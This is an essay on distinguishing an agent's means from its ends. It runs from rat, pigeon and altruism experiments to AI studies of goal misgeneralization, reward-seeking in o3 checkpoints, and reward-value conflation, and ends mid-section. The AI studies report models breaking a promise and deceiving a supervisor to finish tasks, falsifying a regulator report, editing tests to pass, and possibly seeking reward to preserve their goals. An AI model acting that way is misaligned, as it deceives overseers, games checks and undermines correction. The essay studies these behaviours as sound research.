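| Why she spreads fertiliser | Her cellar is already full | Fertiliser stops working | A large crop is certain anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat the harvest | stops | stops | stops |
| She enjoys spreading it | continues | continues | continues |
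| To impress the neighbours with the crop | continues | stops | stops |

If an experimenter only filled the cellar, she could not tell the gardener who wants to impress people from the one who enjoys spreading fertiliser. If she only guaranteed the crop, she could not tell the gardener who wants to impress people from the one who wants to eat the crop.

The gardener also has to know about the change. If someone secretly swapped the fertiliser for sand, all three gardeners would go on spreading it. Experimenters therefore often change only what their subjects believe, as Bohren and colleagues did when they told employers the true average scores of each group.

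### Rats and spoiled food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Away from the lever, they then taught each rat to dislike one of the two foods by making it ill after it ate that food. When the rats got the lever back, those that had learned to dislike the food they had earned pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

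The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing leads to something nasty. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. Illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

This technique, called *outcome devaluation*, makes Y worthless. The result suggests that the rats pressed the lever for the food. But they did not stop pressing altogether, and Dickinson speculated that the remaining presses were habitual.

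In an experiment published in 1982, Adams varied how much rats were trained to press a lever for food. After he devalued the food, rats that had pressed for it 100 times pressed less, but rats that had pressed 500 times pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual explanation is that practice turns pressing into a habit triggered by the sight of the lever, regardless of the food's value. However, a rat that had come to enjoy pressing would behave the same way, so the test doesn't show whether the means had become an end or the rat had stopped acting for any end.

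In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect of long training in people, but Colwill and Rescorla had found in the 1980s that well-trained rats could still respond to devaluation. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of this research, it is not straightforward to show that an action is a habit. The evidence is usually that behaviour did not change, and there can be other reasons for that.

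*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives the example of a rat that has learned to get sugar water while hungry and is then made thirsty instead. An experimenter would expect thirst to change how much the rat values the sugar water and how hard it works for it. If the rat works just as hard as before, she may conclude that it was not acting on a desire for sugar water. But rats adjust only if they have already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, making the rat thirsty doesn't change how much it wants the sugar water.

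### Evidence of a belief and a desire

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action is intentional. As *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them, the *belief criterion* requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome, and the *desire criterion* requires evidence that it wants the outcome. Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, experimenters have to change the relationship between the action and the outcome.

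One way to separate a means from an end is to give an animal food whether or not it acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then provides the same food independently of the lever. The animal presses less. The free food supplies Y (food) without X (pressing), but it also weakens the link between them, because pressing now makes less difference to whether food arrives. The animal might press less because it is full, but experimenters can check this by teaching it two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water. If free pellets reduced only lever pressing, a general loss of appetite would not explain the result.

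A stricter test is to make the action prevent the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. If the pigeon was pecking to get food, and could learn that pecking now prevented it, it should have stopped permanently.

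The pigeon alternated between pecking the stimulus and leaving it alone, completing this cycle twice in 40 trials. While it pecked, no food came, so the stimulus stopped signaling food and the pigeon lost interest in it. Food then began to follow the stimulus again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. Getting food by not pecking made it peck again, which is hard to explain if pecking was a means to food. The pigeon seems to have responded to the stimulus as a sign of food.

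The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that animals in such experiments may still get food often enough to keep believing that their action works. In one experiment, chicks had to back away from a food bowl to reach it, and those that kept approaching it still got food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't account for the pigeon's cycles. They accept that no single experiment can settle whether an action is intentional, since one can always revise a background assumption. But they worry more about wrongly calling an action intentional than about missing a real intention, because people readily attribute beliefs and desires even to sunflowers that turn towards the light.

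### Helping someone who is in pain

The psychologist Daniel Batson used the third manipulation to study why people help. Someone who helps a person in pain may want to end that person's suffering, or may only want relief from the discomfort of watching it. Helping achieves both, but if the observer can leave, she can get the relief without helping.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch another young woman, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks. (She was an actress, and the shocks were not real.) Each student then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in her place. Some students believed they could leave soon if they did not help, while others believed they would have to watch until the end. The experimenters also varied how much empathy the students felt, by telling them that Elaine's values and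 interests were very similar to theirs or very different. The table shows how many students offered to take her place.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who felt little empathy helped only when they couldn't leave, so they behaved as if they wanted relief from the sight of Elaine's pain. Nearly all of those who felt more empathy helped even when they could leave, so they apparently weren't trying to escape that sight.

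Each cell had only 11 students, so the percentages in the top row represent 2 and 7 people. But according to In-Mind's *Altruism*, researchers have run more than half a dozen experiments with this logic, and ease of escape consistently made a difference when empathy was low.

But leaving the room doesn't bring every kind of relief. A student who walked out might expect to feel guilty on the way home, or worry about what the experimenter would think of her. Batson and his colleagues spent much of the 1980s testing such alternatives to altruism one by one. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list disapproval, guilt and shame among those Batson's group tested, and describe the support for altruism as impressive.

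Robert Cialdini nevertheless had two objections. The first, from 1987, was that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. The escape experiments could not rule this out, because leaving would not cheer them up. He and his colleagues gave some participants a placebo and told them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so that helping (X) could not improve their mood (Y). These participants helped less, even though they felt a lot of empathy. Batson's group responded in 1989 by supplying Y without X. They told participants that they would soon have an experience that would improve their mood whether or not they helped, and those who felt a lot of empathy still helped as much.

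Cialdini objected in 1997 that whatever makes us feel empathy for people also makes us feel that they are partly the same as us, so we may help them partly for our own sake. In three studies, he and his colleagues measured both empathy and this sense of "oneness". Once they took oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted people's willingness to help.

In other words, oneness screened off empathy. But this part of the argument is statistical and has the same weakness as the regressions with an imperfect record of Y. If people report oneness more accurately than empathy, the analysis can attribute some of empathy's effect to oneness. It is also unclear whether helping someone because she feels like part of oneself counts as selfish. That depends on what we mean by "self", which we can't settle with any of the three manipulations.

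### A coin that was always in the same place

The best-known early example for AI systems comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program received a reward only for reaching the coin, and it became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

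In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so a program that pursued either one would have earned the same reward. The same problem arises at the site where the plot with more fertiliser always has the larger predicted harvest.

This might not have been apparent from the program's scores alone. In another experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way still got the coin in 59 per cent of levels after the researchers randomised the coin's position. But a baseline program got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. The difference of 3.5 percentage points might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

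Moving the coin showed that the program's goal was not the coin, but the goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the program could pass through. The program reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But its *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic's estimates therefore fitted the goal of reaching the wall, even though the program's actions fitted the goal of going right.

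They also designed a game in which a means turned into something like an end. The program had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The program went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

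The CoinRun problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. The program did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Both fixes work because the designers know which two things to separate and can reward one without the other.

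### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

More varied training may not help if a system has learned to want the reward itself. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, an automated process called a *grader* scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that only wants a high score will behave like one that wants to do what they intend, however varied the training.

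In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two aims by changing what models believed. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper counts a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Suppose the gardener feeds her family and also enters her vegetables in a competition. If the judge and her family like the same vegetables, we can't tell whom she is trying to please. But we could convince her that the judge prefers carrots and her family prefers beans, and see what she grows. She might grow carrots because she likes them herself, so we would also convince an identical twin of the reverse and compare what they grow.

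With a language model, the researchers can make the twin by copying it. They taught one copy that the grader prefers some feature *f* of computer code and that another party D prefers the alternative, and taught the second copy the reverse. If R is how often a copy's code has feature *f*, their measure is

R(grader wants *f*, D wants the alternative) − R(grader wants the alternative, D wants *f*).

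A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, and one that always follows D scores −100. A model that uses *f* 90 per cent of the time, regardless of what anyone wants, scores 0 because its own coding preference cancels out.

Percentage points are a poor measure for features that a model almost never or almost always uses, because the rate has little room to change. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of how many times a feature appears for each time it does not. On this scale, an increase from 1 to 5 per cent is about as large as one from 50 to 84 per cent.

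The three features, all matters of style, were whether the model built lists in a single line of code (a *list comprehension*) or with a longer loop, whether it used single or double quotation marks, and which of two ways it used to handle errors. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law about code, which a model would have little reason to care about.

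### How they changed the beliefs

Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, and this sometimes works. In one example, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model gave an even number. However, a model may not believe the prompt, or may suspect a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, took a conflict between grader and users to be a test and wrote the code that the users preferred. A model that follows the users because it thinks a hidden grader will reward it is still reward-seeking, but it would look loyal to the users.

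The researchers instead trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated the preferences as established facts. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, with about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents covered what the grader or another party wanted. The researchers left out descriptions of how AI models behave because the models could simply have imitated them.

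In early experiments, each model learned about only one party's preference, and the results were ambiguous. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using list comprehensions after reading that European law required them, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might learn what the grader likes and assume that users like it too. Once the documents say that users want the opposite, this assumption can no longer explain why the model does what the grader likes.

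To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. For example, when the researchers set the grader's preferences against users' preferences, the version trained to please the grader scored 81 points on list comprehensions.

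Three other sets of tasks gave less clear results, with the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had not learned its role very well, partly because gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with. That is plausible, but this kind of error would make a model seem more reward-seeking than it is. A change in the score between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the score itself.

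### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of its training. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not directly describe the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features and six pairs of parties, with each pair used both ways round. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

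Averaged over all the tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the scores changed much less. The increase was clear on the short programming tasks and on one other closely examined set, but smaller and less certain on two more.

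The small changes for the other pairs suggest that o3 did not become more obedient to everyone, but they do not rule out that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. If a model had always wanted to please the grader and never cared about the others, better absorption would raise its score only in conflicts involving the grader. The researchers investigated this explanation and several others, such as longer reasoning giving later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase.

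They then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per case.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
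| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points for the early checkpoint and 78 points for the late one. In one attempt, the late checkpoint's reasoning included that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, that its own score usually depended on passing the tests, and that it was about to deceive the supervisor. It used the tool anyway. The difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second scenario, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

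Before it saw any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed very little. Perhaps it had already assumed this, as one would expect after long training on tasks with tests to pass.

The method also gave sensible results for two models trained by another group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Both had learned to cheat at programming tasks by editing the tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average score of 86 points for siding with the grader on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the score rose only from 2 to 15. These results fit Redwood's earlier impression that the first model sought reward more strongly.

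### What the contrast leaves open

All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The researchers tested retrained copies, so they had to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They also had to adjust the documents and the training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If the method detected no reward-seeking in a new model, the model might not be reward-seeking, or it might not have adopted the beliefs, just as the thirsty rat may not have learned what sugar water is like when thirsty. More capable models might also notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

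The method's main limitation here is that it does not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it for a further purpose. A model might try to please the grader because it wants to keep its current goals and expects that training would otherwise change them. Both kinds of model would side with the grader in every conflict above. The study shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the grader rewarded, so honesty was largely a means. Reward could also be a means, just as the large crop is a means of impressing the neighbours.

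One could find out by using the same technique with documents that say scores no longer affect a model's training or whether people use it. A model that wanted reward as protection would then have no reason to seek it, while one that wanted reward for its own sake would keep seeking it. Asking the model would probably work less well, because models that reason a lot about graders may also reason about which answer the questioner wants.

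### Preferences that fit the odds

The previous experiments tested what models do. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reports a test of instrumental value in what language models say they prefer. The researchers repeatedly asked each model to choose between two described outcomes, then used the answers to work out a utility for each outcome.

The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. For our gardener, rich soil might lead to a good harvest with probability 0.7 and poor soil with probability 0.2. If a good harvest has utility 1, a bad one has utility 0 and she values soil only for what it leads to, then rich soil should have utility 0.7 and poor soil 0.2. They measured how far each model's utilities were from the closest set of utilities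 that fits this pattern.

The formula fitted the utilities of larger models better. It fitted poorly when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so it does not simply fit any set of numbers.

We would expect this result if larger models value some things as means, but it does not prove that they do. A gardener who liked rich soil for its own sake, and happened to like it 0.7 times as much as a good harvest, would fit the result perfectly too. Language models learn from text by people who mostly speak well of things that lead to good results, so they could have picked up a separate liking for each. We could distinguish the two explanations by convincing a model that rich soil ruins harvests. If it valued the soil only as a means, its preference should reverse. The poor fit with unrealistic probabilities does not demonstrate such a reversal.

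### Whether a grader likes long answers

We can ask a similar question about *reward models*, which are programs trained on people's judgements to predict how good people would consider an answer. They often give long answers higher scores. This could be because long answers tend to contain more useful information, which makes length a sign of quality, or because the model rewards length for its own sake.

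Comparing long answers with short ones can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways too. In RATE, a method first released in 2024 by David Reber and colleagues, a language model rewrites a long answer to make it short, then rewrites the short version to make it long again. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. They don't use the original answer in the comparison because rewriting also changes other things, such as correcting typing errors or making the tone more uniform. Both rewritten versions have been through the language model, so these other changes should largely cancel out, as a model's own preferences about code did in the experiments on o3.

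For at least one reward model, they found that the simple comparison exaggerated the effect of length. Their method still can't separate length from everything that changes with it. If the short version leaves out a useful example and the long one adds one back, the reward model may be scoring the example rather than the length.

### The alternatives nobody tested

In all these experiments, the conclusion depends on which alternatives the experimenters thought of. Adams and Dickinson separated the food from pressing the lever, but illness puts a rat off everything about a food, so they could not tell whether the rats had wanted its taste or its calories. Batson's students could escape the sight of Elaine but not their own sadness, and this became a problem for his conclusion only when Cialdini pointed it out. Langosco and colleagues could build a wall that lets the program through because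 they had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with three other parties, and they acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that looking only for AI systems that care about reward will miss similar motives that are at least about as plausible. For example, a model that wanted developers to keep using it would always side with the grader as long as high scores helped it stay in use, which they usually do.

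## Whether the criterion describes a pattern in choices or what the agent values

The commenter who proposed the equations had a worry that goes beyond untested alternatives. We can set it out as an argument:

1. A rule that predicts an agent's preferences from X and Y shows that her preferences vary with X and Y.
2. Someone's preferences can vary with a feature she doesn't care about.
3. So even a rule that is never wrong may not tell us what she cares about.

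The commenter noticed that this also applies to the claim that a gardener only cares about her harvest, and so does not depend on circular wants.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the second premise with someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. The coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. In Dietrich and List's theory, the properties that are salient to her on a given occasion are her reasons for her preference. But if we say that the only salient property is the colour of the cup, and that she ranks red above blue, we predict the same preference and still satisfy the theory's two axioms.

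One could exclude the cups by defining a salient property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. Schwarz points out that we then can't use salience to explain what a reason is. It also becomes unclear what salience has to do with attention, although Dietrich and List wanted to explain changes in preference by changes in what people attend to.

People also give reasons that don't mention anything they value. If someone carries an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a good reason, but it is not something she values. When we describe her options fully, as "dry, with one arm in an awkward position" and "wet, with both hands free", we can see that she prefers the first because it keeps her dry. So we can't learn what people value just by recording the reasons they give.

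### Swapping the cups

We can remove much of the doubt by serving the coffee in blue cups and the tea in red. Someone who likes red cups will switch to tea, while someone who likes the taste of coffee will not. The rule "prefers red cups" only seemed to fit because nobody had tested it on enough combinations. Langosco and colleagues ran essentially the same test when they moved the coin.

But some properties always occur together. Every plot that is free of frost nine years in ten has frost one year in ten, yet a gardener may find the first description more attractive. Schwarz notes that to explain such framing effects, Dietrich and List would have to count these as two properties, although every outcome that has one also has the other. No swap can therefore change one property while keeping the other.

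We can also keep the claim that she chooses by cup colour if we use a more contrived rule, such as "she prefers red cups until the day of the swap and blue cups afterwards". Another swap would refute this rule, but we could then write a longer one. These rules fit every choice so far, so we must reject them for another reason, presumably that "she likes coffee" is simpler.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

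Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person as a pair made up of a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person does.

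They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so she has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every reward function fits, since we can always pair it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. The obvious response is to choose the simplest pair, and they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Unfortunately, these three pairs are among the simplest:

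| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the gardener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows one fixed policy regardless of reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |

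The pair in the middle row is essentially Shah's construction. We can write a program for any of the three pairs using only her policy and a few extra lines. Any other pair that fits also generates her policy, so its program can't be much shorter.

There is a further problem even if we find the right pair. Suppose the gardener wants large harvests and plans fairly well. Her behaviour also fits a gardener who wants small harvests and always does what would make sense if she wanted large ones. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

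(−p)(−R) = p(R),

and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Swaps don't help here, because the reversed planner also fits the agent's behavior in any new garden. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with an older problem in inferring goals, which observers can solve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. They also show that if an assistant acts on such inferences while every reward function remains possible, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

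People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. We call that a bias, but we don't call it a bias when someone pays more for better chocolate, even though the behaviour in both cases is just that the price a person will pay varies with something else.

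### Replies to the result

One critic objected that the argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could instead posit an empty universe with a law that lists everything that happens. Yet preferring simpler explanations seems to work well in physics. The critic also pointed out that a realistic account of a person could be very complicated and still be the simplest available. The shortest program that reproduces the gardener's behaviour might work by calculating what she wants and how she would try to get it. A search for short programs would then find the right pair before any of the three in the table.

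Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict events, whereas someone who can already predict the gardener perfectly still has to separate her goals from her mistakes. A sensible pair also specifies how large each mistake is, which is extra information unless there is a simple way to work it out from her behaviour. This is plausible, but the critic is right that the paper doesn't prove it, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.

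The reversed pair doesn't depend on that conjecture. Simplicity is a weak reason to favour the original, because the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer in most programming languages, and switching to another reasonable language might make a bigger difference than that. A better reason is that the reversed gardener hardly counts as wanting small harvests, since she never does anything to get one. That is a normative assumption, though not a very controversial one.

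Another reply was that people tell us about their goals and mistakes. Someone who says she would exercise instead of watching television if she were more rational seems to be telling us which part of her behaviour is the mistake. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, answers that talking is also behaviour, and that we would not take a dishonest politician's speech literally. We need some assumptions before we can use what people say as evidence.

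However, Armstrong also rejects the conclusion that we can't know anything about other people's preferences. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm start making sense of psychology papers and novels, and it could learn the rest from those. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. For example, he thinks the bias in the social security experiment is more like a taste than like hindsight bias. A reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because many biases affect the two differently while the underlying preferences stay the same.

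### A reward that fits every judgement

When two accounts of an agent predict the same choices, it still matters which is right if someone else acts on the account. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

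Their main example has three states, which we can illustrate with a gardening robot. The robot spends most of its time waiting for the plot to be ready, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each day. It then spreads fertiliser, which is worth −1 to the gardener because of the smell. The next day it can either bring in a harvest worth 20 to her and go back to waiting, or spread more fertiliser. A full cycle of waiting, fertilising once and harvesting takes 102 days on average and is worth 20 − 1 = 19 to her.

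Now suppose the robot's designers give it the right reward for everything except spreading fertiliser, for which they give it +1 instead of −1.

| What the robot does | Average value to the gardener per day | Average reward to the robot per day |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in each harvest | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Spreads fertiliser forever | −1 | 1 |

The robot earns the most reward by spreading fertiliser forever, which is the worst possible result for the gardener. Any reward for fertiliser above about 0.2 would have the same effect, even though 0.2 is only a hundredth of the reward for a harvest.

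Marklund and colleagues call this *conflating* reward with value. The *value* of a state includes everything it is expected to lead to. In the garden, a day of spreading fertiliser has a value about 18.6 higher than a day of waiting, because a harvest can follow immediately. If the robot's reward were 93 per cent the gardener's true reward and 7 per cent value, it would spread fertiliser forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

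Their explanation of how conflation arises bears directly on the commenter's doubt. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short sequences of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each sequence. But the gardener may approve of a robot about to spread fertiliser because she is thinking of the harvest. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, then with unlimited data the method learns value and uses it as reward. A robot that maximises the learned function never brings in a harvest, even though the function predicts the gardener's judgements perfectly.

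The theorem about slight conflation covers only this example, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But something similar has happened in practice. A program playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward, learned from human feedback, was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist that repeatedly gets a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because it would get no more reward once the patient was cured.

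In these cases the agent can reach the real goal only rarely, but can stay at an intermediate step for as long as it likes. Rewarding a means to a goal is not always harmful, and designers often do it deliberately to speed up learning. One known method does this without changing which policies are best. In the garden, the robot would get a bonus when it starts spreading fertiliser and lose it when it stops. Another approach is to change the human judgements. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether researchers can get people to express preferences in the way the algorithm assumes.

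### Revealed preference: nothing beyond the pattern

According to revealed preference theory, which is still influential in economics, a preference is just a pattern in choices. On this view, to say that the gardener values the harvest is only to describe a pattern in the gardener's choices, and once enough swaps have ruled out the red cups, there is nothing further to find out. The theory is attractive for predicting how much coffee people will buy, because it makes no assumptions about what goes on in their heads.

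Daniel Hausman and others object that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the person believes. A gardener who buys a bag of sand labelled "fertiliser" doesn't prefer sand. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that we need some facts about the mind to describe the options, but argues that this concession is limited. We can say that the gardener chose what she took to be fertiliser and still treat her preference as just a pattern in such choices.

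Critics also say that under this theory preferences can't explain choices, because a pattern can't explain itself and doesn't cause anything. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can unify many facts instead of naming a cause. For example, "she prefers large harvests" brings hundreds of separate choices under one description.

Revealed preference theory can distinguish means from ends if the pattern of choices includes what the gardener would choose after learning that fertiliser doesn't work. The most serious difficulty is that people can apparently want different things without ever choosing differently. For example, a gardener might want a harvest she will never see. By averaging out the hidden variables, we could describe someone who only enjoys certain activities but would make the same choices. A revealed preference theorist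 has to deny that their preferences differ or find a possible choice on which they would differ.

### Mentalism: a state that causes the choices

Mentalists hold that a preference is a mental state that helps cause choices. Hausman takes it to be an overall comparison of the alternatives that covers everything the person considers relevant. Dietrich and List defended mentalism in a 2016 paper by comparing mental states to electrons. We can't observe either directly, but our best theories refer to them, and what we do observe is evidence for them. On this view, the commenter's "really" has a clear meaning. The taste of coffee matters to someone if her liking for it causes her choices, and the red cups don't matter if their colour plays no part in those choices.

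It is hard to say which inner state counts as the preference. Suppose we had a robot's complete source code, with every name replaced by a random string. We might find a part that stores something about harvests and affects what the robot does. Beliefs and preferences both do that, and we might be able to swap the labels "belief" and "preference" without changing any of the connections. We could add that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, but that is also an assumption we bring to the code.

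Perhaps no part of the robot's code can be called a preference. An observer might be able to calculate the robot's preferences from a thousand numbers, although the robot never does this calculation. A mentalist can reply that the preference is then a property of the whole system, as temperature is a property of a gas and not of any one molecule. This seems reasonable, but it makes mentalism harder to distinguish from the next view.

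### Interpretationism: the best overall reading

Interpretationists such as David Lewis and Daniel Dennett hold that an agent has whatever desires the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. A good interpretation has to fit what the agent does and also portray the agent as reasonably sensible, with beliefs that suit its evidence and desires that suit its actions.

An interpretationist can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result that we need normative assumptions to infer what an agent wants from its behavior, and add that these assumptions are part of what it means to want something. On this view, an interpretation on which the gardener always does the opposite of what she wants is a bad one, even if it predicts her behavior perfectly.

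The view also makes it easier to credit AI systems with desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that language models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. They think cases where a model introduces a new name and uses it to refer to something challenge this idea. For an interpretationist, if beliefs and desires explain such behaviour well, that is direct evidence that the model has them. Patterns in the model's behaviour as a whole are enough, so we don't need to find an internal state that corresponds to each belief or desire.

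But interpreters may disagree about what is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other research, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the best interpretation depends on standards of what is sensible, what the gardener wants might depend on who is interpreting her. An interpretationist could accept this for borderline cases, and hope that every reasonable standard implies that she wants a harvest.

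Many philosophers also think that what an agent values depends on its internal workings. An enormous table that listed a response to every possible situation could behave just like the gardener, but it seems odd to say that the table wants vegetables. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look for both internal representations and dispositions to act in language models. They argue that the models meet key conditions for representation according to several theories. This doesn't settle what the models want, since a system can represent harvests without being disposed to pursue them.

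### Reward theories: what the learning system reinforces

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that to want a harvest is, roughly, to represent harvests in a way that makes them count as rewards for one's learning system. When a harvest comes in, the system strengthens whatever led to it. This explains why desire is connected with both pleasure and action without being the same as either. The theory also gives us something to look for besides choices, since neuroscientists can study the human brain's reward system.

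Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the reward function developers write for an AI system determines how training changes the program, and that the program need not rank outcomes by it as it would by a utility function. He makes an exception for programs that explicitly search for the actions with the most reward. If we defined what a program wants as whatever its training rewarded, we would have to say that the CoinRun program wanted the coins it ran past. Some researchers replied that they had understood Turner's point for years and that calling reward an "objective" was a matter of terminology. These objections don't affect the point about what trained programs want.

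Schroeder could answer that the reward function belongs to the training process and not to the program, so it isn't the program's own representation of anything. But then it is unclear whether a trained model has any desires on his theory. A person's reward system keeps operating throughout her life, whereas developers often stop changing a model's internal numbers before anyone uses it. It would be strange if a model that pursued a goal stopped wanting it when training ended.

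### Loss and dopamine

The commenter said that a machine-learning model doesn't "really" value reward or low loss any more than our brains "really" value dopamine. *Loss* measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

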